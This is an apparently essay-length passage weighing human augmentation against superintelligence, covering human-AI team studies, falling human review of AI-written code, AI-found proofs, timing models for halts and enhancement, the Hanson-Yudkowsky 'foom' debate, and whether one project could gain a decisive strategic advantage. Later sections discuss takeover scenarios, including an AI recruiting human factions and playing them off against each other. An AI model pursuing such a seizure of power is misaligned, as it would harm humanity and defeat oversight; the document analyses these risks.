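Most of these experiments may have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 trials in which participants never found out whether they or the AI had been right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. Teams trailed the better partner by 0.31 when participants saw the AI's explanations but not the correct answers, and beat it by 0.30, with a wide margin of error, when they saw both. None of the experiments compared people who got feedback with people who did not, so the difference may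 have some other cause.

Teams of people and AI do sometimes outperform strong AI systems working without people. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested people who had to decide how much stock to order, with advice from a language model that was itself advised by a standard ordering algorithm. These teams scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, a person with the algorithm and a language model with the algorithm.

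Practice and a sensible division of labour could therefore keep people useful for longer than we would expect from the averages. AI tools easily meet the timing condition, but unlike an implant or a gene, they may help a person compete for only a few years, until the person's help no longer improves the AI's work.

### Programmers

The experiments mostly measured short tasks. Programming offers evidence from ordinary work over many months.

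In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted their pull requests, proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. The study linked a factor of about 1.5 to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and it is unclear how much of it AI caused.

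The maturing time *D* was short but not zero. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came with further use. The quarter of developers who used AI most produced about three times as much as before, while light users gained nothing. Higher output may also have caused some of the heavier use, since productive developers have more work to give to an AI.

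The human part of the work soon became a bottleneck. The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company gave people a smaller part of the work because they could not go much faster, which is what the formula would lead a company to do.

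The developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, so quality did not suddenly collapse. He and colleagues point out that this measure misses problems that build up slowly, such as code that is hard to maintain.

Something similar is happening among AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. The review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did, though this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among contributors classed as operators of fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50% at the start of 2024 to below 30%.

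These figures matter for influence as well as competition. A reviewer can still reject a change, however much faster the AI writes, but that power is only formal if the reviewer approves changes without reading them closely.

AI tools have also increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. With every kind of tool in use, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, the number of commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions that users can install) by only 30%.

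Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human stages that come after coding. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, which means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of people to check and release it. The speed-up formula implies that if developers now code 2.8 times as fast and release 1.3 times as much, coding was originally about 36% of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases to no more than about 1.6 times their original level. This estimate is rough, since commits are a poor measure of speed and AI helps with other stages too.

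Customers may be another bottleneck. More new apps have been appearing in major app stores since mid-2025, but judging by downloads and ratings, people do not spend more total time on new apps. Either the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them yet.

MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer teaches, reports that researchers expect better AI to deal with the bottlenecks. That would raise *f* and therefore the limit on speed. It would also leave the people with less to do, so output could rise a lot without them getting any closer to keeping up.

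### Mathematicians

AI has gone further in mathematics, where it now supplies the central ideas of important proofs. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years working towards such a proof.

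Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI. She asked OpenAI's model Astra for a clear statement of what one part of the proof achieved, and it pieced one together from claims all over the paper. She still thought mathematicians had a lot to learn from such proofs, and she could imagine a future that would be "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out.

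People no longer have to read a proof to know that it is right. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about the pattern of prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take 604 days. Although the computer does the checking, people still have to understand the proof themselves.

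People contributed more to a result from November 2026. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it needs no random choices. Researchers had looked for such a method for decades. In a statement quoted by Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the proof carefully, then simplified and clarified it.

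AI replaced these three in finding the ideas, the part of the work for which mathematicians usually get the most credit. But it also augmented their thinking, since they came away understanding a method that nobody had known before, and they produced a version that others can learn from. In Carter and Nielsen's terms, they outsourced the discovery and may have transformed their own thinking by studying it.

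AI could also take over their share of the work. Lean can verify a proof, and Moshkovitz was already using AI to clarify one. Increasingly, people simplify proofs by hand because they want to understand them, and someone who only wants a faster network can use the method without understanding it.

### Learning from machines and losing skill

In an email to Carter and Nielsen about a draft of their essay, the interface designer Bret Victor (2017) argued that a tool augments people only if they end up understanding more about what they are working on. He did not think the font tool met this test, because the user gets a bold letter without having to learn the rule behind it. Borrowing a comparison from the computer scientist Alan Kay, he said that a healthy limb withers if you put a prosthesis on it, and that a bicycle makes riders faster and keeps them fit, while a car lets their muscles waste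 away.

People have learned from superhuman machines in Go, a board game in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a later program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also tried new moves more often, and those moves were more likely to be good. Professionals cannot consult a program during a tournament game, so the players themselves had improved.

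Lisa Schut and colleagues searched inside AlphaZero for chess concepts that did not appear in human games, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters using positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters attempted some of the positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then did better on new positions based on the same concepts. The sample was very small, and practice may explain part of the gain, but the experiment suggests that people can learn at least some of the concepts a superhuman system uses.

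Neither the Go players nor the grandmasters caught up with the machines, so their example gives no reason to expect that people can compete.

Other people have lost skill by working with AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey maths problems to practise. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this harm. Experienced professionals may be at risk too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find bowel growths that can turn cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found such growths 28% of the time before its introduction and 22% of the time afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods,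 so AI may not have caused the whole drop.

The Go players and the students could both get the answer from a machine. The rules of Go make players think unaided in every game that counts, so they study with the machine between games. The students with the ordinary chatbot could skip the thinking. Most jobs resemble the students' practice sessions, because employers have no rule against using AI when it matters. The time workers spend trying a problem alone is also part of the slow human share in the speed-up formula, so a company in a hurry has a reason to cut that time.

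Some tools have the opposite fault and make people work hard for little benefit. In *‘Tools For Thought’ Failure*, Branwen discusses Roam, a program for keeping linked notes that attracted devoted users around 2020. He argues that users of such programs become their own secretaries and librarians, entering references, repairing links and updating old notes, and still have to do all the thinking themselves. The effort is worthwhile for the few people who write a great deal, such as the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who kept a famous collection of index cards. Others eventually give up, and their lives improve. Engelbart had hoped that easier filing would lead to more elaborate arguments, but Branwen thinks that most users of these programs have only made their files more elaborate.

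Branwen's remedy is an AI that would find connections between notes and suggest corrections, which the user would approve in batches, much as writers do with a spelling checker. This would save work, and some corrections, such as fixing a broken link, need little thought. But connecting ideas is the kind of thinking that these tools were supposed to improve, and here the software would do it for the user. A user who approves the AI's connections in batches is much like the programmers who approve its code without comment.

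## Which should come first, smarter people or superintelligence

Whether augmentation or superintelligence comes first is partly a choice, since governments can slow AI companies down and funders can speed up biology research. Some writers want to augment people before anyone builds a superintelligence. Others want to stop AI development until augmentation has worked, and a third group wants to build a safe superintelligence first and leave augmentation to it. They disagree mainly about whether augmented people could change how the arrival of superintelligence turns out.

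### Augmenting people first

In his article for The Conversation, Bostrom favoured enhancing people first, even though he expected this to bring superintelligence sooner. Enhancement could hasten superintelligence and still leave people better able to handle it. Bostrom wanted the builders to understand their system well enough to prove theorems about how it would behave. He disliked methods that could succeed through computing power without such understanding. AI companies have since relied heavily on computing power. More competent builders might insist on a method they understood, even if they also found one sooner.

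Let *g* be the number of percentage points by which more competent people would lower the risk of catastrophe, *y* the number of years by which they would bring superintelligence forward, and *c* the extra risk from each year of preparation lost. Augmentation then lowers the total risk only if

*g* > *c* × *y*

Suppose the risk is 40% with today's people and 30% with more competent ones, and each year sooner that superintelligence arrives adds 2 percentage points. Making people more competent would then be worthwhile if it brought superintelligence forward by up to five years, but not by six.

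Delay has its own risks, which reduce *c*. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that a superintelligence could protect people from most other threats to humanity's survival, including future dangers from synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Delaying it therefore tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others combined. If the other dangers add half a point a year, each lost year adds 1.5 points of risk instead of 2, and the break-even point moves from five years to almost seven.

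Augmenting people earlier would do more harm than good if it sped up dangerous work more than protective work. Benson-Tilsen supports human intelligence amplification (HIA), but in *HIA and X-risk part 2* he looks for ways it could backfire and argues that it might do so in this way. He contrasts "Red" AI research, which scales up proven ideas in huge training runs, with "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Smarter people would speed up Blue research directly, because it depends most on rare insight. Red research depends more on equipment, but it has the money and status to recruit them. Regulation might gain least, because it depends on patient explanation and on politicians taking time to understand the danger.

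Even if augmentation sped up safety researchers as much as AI developers, the safety researchers could still finish second. Suppose that at today's pace developers need 30 years to build a superintelligence and safety researchers need 60 to learn how to align one. If augmentation doubles both speeds, the developers finish in 15 years and the safety researchers in 30. The developers still finish first, and superintelligence arrives 15 years sooner. In this example, safety researchers finish first only if augmentation speeds up their work more than twice as much as AI development.

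In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen gives a reason to expect such an imbalance. He argues that good outcomes generally take more understanding than bad ones. For example, anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Developers can also learn from many failed attempts to build a superintelligence, while safety researchers may get only one chance to align it, so they depend more on thinking ahead. Safety plausibly needs more insight, but smarter people would not necessarily speed it up more. They might make little progress on a very hard problem while quickly solving an easier one.

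The same essay uses the reversal test, an argument from Bostrom's work on enhancement. Making everyone less intelligent would presumably not reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest. Raising it therefore probably helps. But people who worry about hastening AI can reject the first premise, because a less intelligent humanity would take longer to build a superintelligence and might be safer as a result.

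Smarter people can hasten superintelligence or make it safer only while people still do the research. If AI takes over most AI research between 2028 and 2032, children conceived today will be too young to do either. Bostrom's trade-off therefore matters mainly if AI develops slowly, or if a method for enhancing adults' intelligence works soon.

### Stopping AI until people are smarter

Yudkowsky and Soares would stop the developers and let the safety researchers continue. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that Meta AI, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot be allowed to exist. In the timing condition, a halt of *H* years changes the deadline from *T* to *T* + *H*, so a method can influence the outcome if

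*L* + *D* < *T* + *H*

If superintelligence were otherwise five years away, embryo selection would need a halt of 15 to 20 years, because the children would take 20 to 25 years to become researchers. Iterated selection would need a halt of more than 25 years. These halts would last only until the researchers started work, and solving alignment could take them decades more. If it took researchers born through iterated selection 20 years, the halt would have to last more than 45 years.

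A halt delays superintelligence by its full length only if AI makes no progress during it. Benson-Tilsen expects Red research to be easier to police, because large data centres use conspicuous amounts of power and chips. Blue research needs only ordinary computers and conversation, and in his *FAQ* he doubts that anyone could ban it. If superintelligence is five years away at the present pace, and a treaty stops the large training runs but other research continues at a third of that pace, superintelligence will take fifteen years to arrive. The treaty then delays it by ten years, even if the treaty stays in force for fifty.

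Bostrom's later paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which responds to calls for a halt such as Yudkowsky and Soares's, considers only the interests of people who are already alive. A long delay would be bad for them, since many would die before a superintelligence could help them. In Bostrom's models, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and the best strategy is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Such a pause would be far too short to raise enhanced children. Bostrom also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. But the result depends heavily on whose interests count. Someone who also cared about future generations would consider extinction a much greater loss and have more reason to wait.

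Even if a halt held, augmented people might not be trustworthy. One commenter on *New cause area* feared "unaligned" superintelligent humans, perhaps even more than unaligned AI, because people are tribal, emotional and biased. The commenter suggested giving free cognitive enhancement only to people who also agreed to have their character enhanced, for example with greater empathy. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people slightly smarter than Einstein would still have human brains and human feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly, and have them work in an institution with well-designed incentives. They accept that worrying about a power grab is reasonable.

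Those precautions suit adults, whose past behaviour is evidence of their character. Parents choosing an embryo can't know whether it will grow into an altruist. They also can't easily select for kindness, because a trait that is hard to measure is hard to increase, as *HIA and X-risk part 2* notes. An institution could still hire the most trustworthy of the enhanced children once they had grown up, but the others would be just as intelligent and free to work for anyone.

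Writers also disagree about who should be enhanced. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a "crack team" of genetically engineered geniuses. Benson-Tilsen assumes that anyone could use the technology, because he thinks restricting it would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught. He argues that wide access would help the majority restrain people who misused their abilities, though it would also give AI companies more recruits.

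Another commenter on *New cause area* told Benson-Tilsen that he would have little say in how people used the technology. The commenter wrote that if Bulgarians embraced genetic enhancement and Romanians banned it, history suggests that Bulgarians would treat Romanians as inferiors. Benson-Tilsen replied that the enhanced children would vary too much to form a distinct class. He wants the technology to be cheap and widespread, and to be developed first in a liberal, diverse democracy. His reply is convincing for a gain of a few IQ points, but elsewhere he aims for a gain of 105 points, which would leave almost no overlap between enhanced and unenhanced children.

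Some readers object that reprogenetics repeats the mistakes of eugenics, the movement that tried to improve populations by controlling who had children. One commenter on the *FAQ* argued that eugenicists also overpromised, got the details wrong and played to prejudice, and that good motives did not prevent the harm. Benson-Tilsen answers that eugenics let people in power decide which traits were good, whereas he would leave the choice to parents. He proposes a norm against pressuring them, which an independent auditor could enforce. Such a norm would restrain clinics and officials but would do less to limit competition between families. Another reader worried that if enhancement were expensive, people who could not afford it might decide not to have children.

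### Leaving augmentation to a superintelligence

The first of those commenters on *New cause area* also proposed the opposite order, making a safe AI first and then having it develop augmentation faster and more safely than people could. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, they write, extra money for finding drugs by hand helps only until then.

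Suppose that researchers would perfect a brain implant in 2045 on their own, but an aligned superintelligence arrives in 2033 and develops one by 2036. A project that helped the researchers finish by 2040 instead would achieve nothing. To be useful, it would have to produce the implant before 2036 or shorten the three years the AI needs, perhaps by starting a long study now of how electrodes affect living brains.

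This argument works only if the superintelligence is aligned, and Yudkowsky and Soares want augmented researchers because they doubt that anyone else can align one. The argument should therefore persuade only people who expect alignment to be fairly easy.

Some problems have to be solved before superintelligence arrives, even if alignment is easy. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a small group could seize power using AI well short of superintelligence. The group would then control the superintelligence that followed, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. China and the United States might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but whichever built a superintelligence first would no longer have a reason to share.

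Institutions and treaties also take years to negotiate, and leaders may have no time to study once an intelligence explosion has begun, so how well they decide could depend on what they learned beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to start building AI tools now for forecasting, checking arguments and making deals. Such tools could help a negotiator in 2028, when a child conceived today will still be a toddler. The case for deferring spending is therefore much stronger for biology than for tools and training.

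### Benson-Tilsen's reply to "AGI is coming too soon"

In his *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen concedes that reprogenetics would be almost useless if AGI came within 15 years, but he argues that nobody should be more than 80% sure that it will.

He thinks the case for short timelines rests mainly on how quickly AI has improved and on its growing use in AI research. He attributes most of the improvement to imitation. Models do well where people have left plenty of examples, but lag behind people at learning from little data and at forming new concepts. He expects AI to speed up the most important research only slightly, because a shortage of code never held that research back.

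Results from late 2026 make both claims harder to defend. AI supplied the main ideas for the new minimum spanning tree method, and METR tentatively credited AI with most of Anthropic's faster progress on well-specified tasks. But mathematical proofs and well-specified tasks are unusually easy to check, so AI may still struggle to find ideas in fields where success is harder to recognise.

A wide range of dates is still defensible. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that the evidence is too limited to pin down when AI will transform the world. One reader of the *FAQ* suggested that the AI models of 2031 might begin building their own successors, but that AI would learn new skills only as fast as it could train each one. In that case, rapid self-improvement might be many years away, and the deadline could come long after the first AGI. Benson-Tilsen had already argued in *Views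 on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023) that people should prepare for AGI in 20 or 50 years as well as in the next ten.

People who want faster results often tell him to work on adults instead. He says he would if there were a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without one, he expects adult methods to take decades, because each experiment on a brain would take months or years and scientists have no good way to test intelligence gains in animals. Geneticists, by contrast, can learn which genes matter by studying living people. In a reply to a commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he acknowledged that implants or signalling molecules could in theory be much faster.

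He also argues that an extra person makes more difference in a neglected field. In the *FAQ* he asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation or the third on speeding up HIA. But a field may be small because others have judged it hopeless, so the comparison favours HIA only if the work can succeed in time.

Finally, he argues that people might feel less need for AGI if smarter humans were already curing diseases and creating abundance. He expects this effect to be small because many developers want money, power or status.

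### What the work is worth under different deadlines

A project's value depends on how likely each possible deadline is and how much the project would achieve if that deadline were the true one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls the second quantity leverage. Enhancing children has no leverage if the deadline is ten years away, however likely that deadline is.

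In *The benefit of intervening sooner* (tsvibt, 2022), Benson-Tilsen calculated how much having an augmentation method sooner would reduce the risk of catastrophe. In his model, augmented people contribute nothing for the first 20 years after a method becomes available. They then solve alignment in ten successive stages that take two years each on average. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, having the method in 10 years instead of 15 cuts the risk by 1.8 percentage points. At 3% a year, the cut is 3.1 points. The model assumes that augmentation does not affect when AGI arrives, whereas Bostrom expects augmentation to hasten it.

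A constant yearly chance is only one possible belief about *T*. The three invented beliefs below spread the probability differently.

| Deadline *T* | Short | Broad | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 80% | 45% | 15% |
| 10 to 20 years | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 to 30 years | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| 30 to 40 years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 40 to 50 years | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Over 50 years | 3% | 10% | 20% |

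Suppose biologists need 15 years to develop a genetic method, the children need 20 to grow up and train, and their research takes another 10, so the plan finishes in year 45. If extra funding cuts five years from development, it finishes in year 40. That makes a difference only if the deadline falls between years 40 and 45. On the broad belief, the chance of that is half of 5%, or 2.5%.

A 20-year halt that began now would delay every deadline by 20 years. The funding would then matter if the deadline would have fallen between years 20 and 25 without the halt, which has a 6% chance under the broad belief.

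| Chance that five years saved would matter | Short | Broad | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 20-year halt | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| 30-year halt | 5% | 10% | 10% |

A halt multiplies the value of the funding most for people who expect superintelligence soon. A 30-year halt makes the funding ten times as valuable on the short belief, but only twice as valuable on the long belief. Someone with short timelines who wants to fund reprogenetics is therefore mostly betting on a halt. If a 20-year halt has only a one-in-four chance of happening, the figure for the broad belief is about 3.4%, not 6%.

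Like Benson-Tilsen's own figures, these percentages hold only if the plan works and superintelligence would be catastrophic without it. If the plan has a one-in-five chance of working and the chance of catastrophe is even, the benefit of the funding is a tenth as large, or a quarter of a percentage point on the broad belief with no halt. Even this benefit would disappear if enhanced people started work five years sooner and so brought superintelligence five years closer.

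In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund opened a funding round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", with an estimated $2 million to $4 million from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. The round covers technical research and philosophical work on how people should use the results, and the fund planned to announce its recommendations by the end of November. The fund hopes that enhancement will let people "keep pace with AI", but Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares all reject the idea that enhanced people could compete with it.

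The case for such grants does not depend on that hope. Under the broad belief with no halt, saving five years gains a quarter of a percentage point, or about 0.004 points per month. In a world of eight billion people, a grant that saved one month would therefore save about 330,000 lives on average. But nobody knows whether $3 million would save a month, and an equally small chance that the grant hastened a catastrophe would cancel the benefit.

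## Whether one system would pull ahead of everyone else

The deadline *T* depends on the control premise, which is that the most capable system determines what happens to everyone. A fast take-off doesn't guarantee this. If one company's AI went from human level to superintelligence in a month while its rivals made no progress, the AI or its owner might be able to overrule everyone else. If hundreds of companies' AIs made the same jump in the same month, the world would change just as fast, but no company would have a lead. A fast take-off makes augmented people powerless only if the gains stay with one system or its owner.

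### UberTool and Engelbart's team

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for a sudden, runaway rise in one AI's abilities. The collection opens with an imaginary company that Hanson called UberTool.

Hanson started from the fact that tools help people make other tools. If tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A, all three can get better together. His hypothetical company, UberTool, has found an unusually promising set of such tools and plans to spend millions of dollars getting them to improve one another. It will sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even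 a tiny chance. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Engelbart's team, which planned to use each tool to build better ones, was the closest thing to a real UberTool that Hanson knew of. Engelbart never claimed that the team might take over the world, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Still, Hanson noted that the team's tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving its tools.

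Hanson doubted that Engelbart had missed some crucial idea, or that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have helped him much. Most tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few big ideas, and the small improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users. A company that hides its tools, as UberTool plans to, cuts itself off from most of those people. Hanson asked why anyone who found UberTool implausible should expect a small team of AIs, or a single AI, to do any better.

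Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He used the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose it makes itself 20% faster, which gives it time to find a few more improvements. The total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and stops at 25%. If each gain produces a further gain *k* times as large, a first gain of *g* adds up to

*g* ÷ (1 − *k*)

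as long as *k* is below 1. In the compiler's case *k* is 0.2. A first gain of 10% would grow to 12.5% with the same *k*, and to 100% if *k* were 0.9. If *k* were 1 or more, the gains would add up without limit.

A computer mouse has a low *k* because people still have to do nearly all the work of designing the next computer. Yudkowsky contrasted it with an imaginary mouse that raised Engelbart's IQ by one point with every click. He ranked improvements by how far their effects spread. Knowing how much weight steel can bear ranks above working out how to build one bridge, because it helps with many bridges. Better scientific methods improve knowledge of every kind, and a change to how the brain itself works would affect all of these, which makes it the deepest kind of improvement. An AI that redesigned its own thinking would make this kind of change. An implant or a gene that made people smarter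 would also count, but each round of improvement would take years or decades.

Hanson objected that modern computers surely raise office workers' productivity by more than the 10% Yudkowsky had suggested, even when the work is making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that only the part of the gain that goes into making still better tools counts. The team's size matters for the same reason. If a company creates 1% of the technology it depends on and becomes 50% more productive, that technology improves only 0.5% faster.

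Both explanations fit the failure of Engelbart's team, but they lead to different predictions about AI. AI systems that do AI research complete much of the feedback loop that Engelbart left incomplete, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this has begun. That does not settle whether one company could then do without the rest of the world.

### Whether improvements would spread

By the end of the debate, Hanson thought the main disagreement was about what he called locality. Based on past trends, he thought people should watch for a transition over several years to worldwide growth a hundred to a thousand times faster than today's. Yudkowsky expected a leap within weeks or hours, inside a single AI.

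Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small parts that developers can add or replace separately. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, and developers follow common standards, the whole industry might grow very fast without any project getting far ahead. One project could pull away only by finding a rapid series of architectural insights, each making it capable enough to find the next. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective. Hanson thought even that would be nowhere near enough, and he had seen no sign of such a series in AI research. According to AI Impacts, he later compared intelligence to living things and industry, which advance through many small changes.

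A mailing list contributor had raised the same question earlier, in *Two draft papers*. People share knowledge through language and copying, so a small group discovers little for itself compared with what it gets from everyone else. The contributor asked why a single AI's improvements would not spread to other AIs and to people in the same way, or through trade.

Yudkowsky answered that it would be hard for AIs to share concepts and improvements. Two AIs that had each learned about apples would have formed their own concepts, so their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. An improvement to one AI's program would not work in another AI with a different design. Hanson replied that new technologies always start out in a confusing variety of forms and later settle on a few.

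The retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges Hanson the clear winner on this point. AI developers have largely settled on one kind of neural network, the transformer, and an improvement to it helps with speech, images and text. Developers can even combine two image generators derived from the same original by averaging their internal numbers. The retrospective also favours Hanson on computing power, because much of the progress since 2012 came from running old methods on far more hardware. It favours Yudkowsky on other questions, such as whether AI would come before software copies of human brains.

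Because hardware is important, a small, unknown team is less likely to overtake the world. But this also means that only organisations that can afford enormous numbers of chips can work at the frontier. Developers can now share improvements easily, but they can still refuse to share them.

In the debate, Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Leaks, common standards and dependence on one another's products narrow the gap. Unequal resources, legal barriers to sharing and any tendency for past winners to win again widen it. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added another factor, how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Hanson said that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry left competitors much less unequal. He thought the inequality shrank mainly because information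 leaked more easily.

### How long a lead has to be

Katja Grace (2014) writes in *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage, that leading projects in the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Whether a lead of a few months is enough to prevail over everyone else depends on how fast the take-off is.

Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. If take-off lasts ten years, the second project is 95% of the way through when the first finishes. If it lasts three months, the first project finishes three months before the second starts.

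Being a short time behind the leader can also mean being far less capable, because progress may be fastest near the end. The table shows how much more capable the leader would be if AI capability doubled at a steady rate.

| Time for capability to double | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| Four months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| One month | 8 times | 64 times |
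| Two weeks | 90 times | 8,200 times |

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed to Grace's guide, doubted that any project would get far enough ahead to outcompete the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to do so, which would mean doubling its capability about every two weeks if it had a six-month lead. By the same reasoning, a project with $100 billion and the same lead would need only a hundredfold increase, or a doubling about every four weeks.

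One reader objected that a project might not need to outproduce the whole world if it could overpower the largest armies or steal what others make. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to producing things than to war. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to steal the world's resources.

Another reader gave the example of Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Others replied that the Spaniards had help from disease and large numbers of local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies how AI might develop, thought this made the example more apt, because an AI could also recruit human factions and play them off against each other. An AI might then benefit more from being ahead in persuasion than in production.

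Kokotajlo has also argued that a project could gain a decisive advantage without a sudden leap. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), he assumed that AI would make progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier. Germany in 1939, for example, would probably have beaten all the armies of 1910 together. At his assumed speeds, thirty years of progress would take between about four months and three years.

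Kokotajlo imagined a leading company whose one-year lead shrinks to six months, and compared this to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, the correct figure would be 5 to 50 years. Six months would meet his thirty-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times as fast. He put the chance that one project would gain the ability to take over at 30% or more, but that estimate depends on speeds in the upper part of his range.

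His explanation of how a lead could grow is more convincing. A project can use everyone's published discoveries as well as its own secret ones. Suppose the leader makes 10 discoveries a month and hides them, while its rivals together make 100 and publish them all. After a year the leader has 1,320 to work with and the rivals have 1,200. If the rivals shared their discoveries only with one another, the leader would have only 120. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few very able people talking face to face.

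Leaks would shorten the leading project's lead, but perhaps not by enough to stop it from pulling ahead. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery from spreading abroad, but preventing leaks from a whole economy is much harder than preventing them from one laboratory.

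*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) sets a higher standard for a decisive advantage, requiring an effective answer to every move opponents could make. Predicting opponents often takes exponentially more computation as the problem grows, so a machine with ten times the computing power might predict only slightly further ahead. On this account, a small lead in intelligence would not be decisive by itself. But a project that got ahead by luck might use the time before others caught up to make its lead permanent.

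A project could also have the advantage and still not take over. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo points out that the project's leaders might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail.

### Many services instead of one mind

Most of these arguments treat the leading AI as a single actor. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a different kind of superintelligence, made up of many AI services that each perform a limited task. A translation service could draw on superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and engineering but would only translate. Other services would design medicines or aircraft, and some would develop new services when people asked for them. AI would still improve AI, perhaps very fast, but through a whole system of research tools instead of one machine that rewrote itself.

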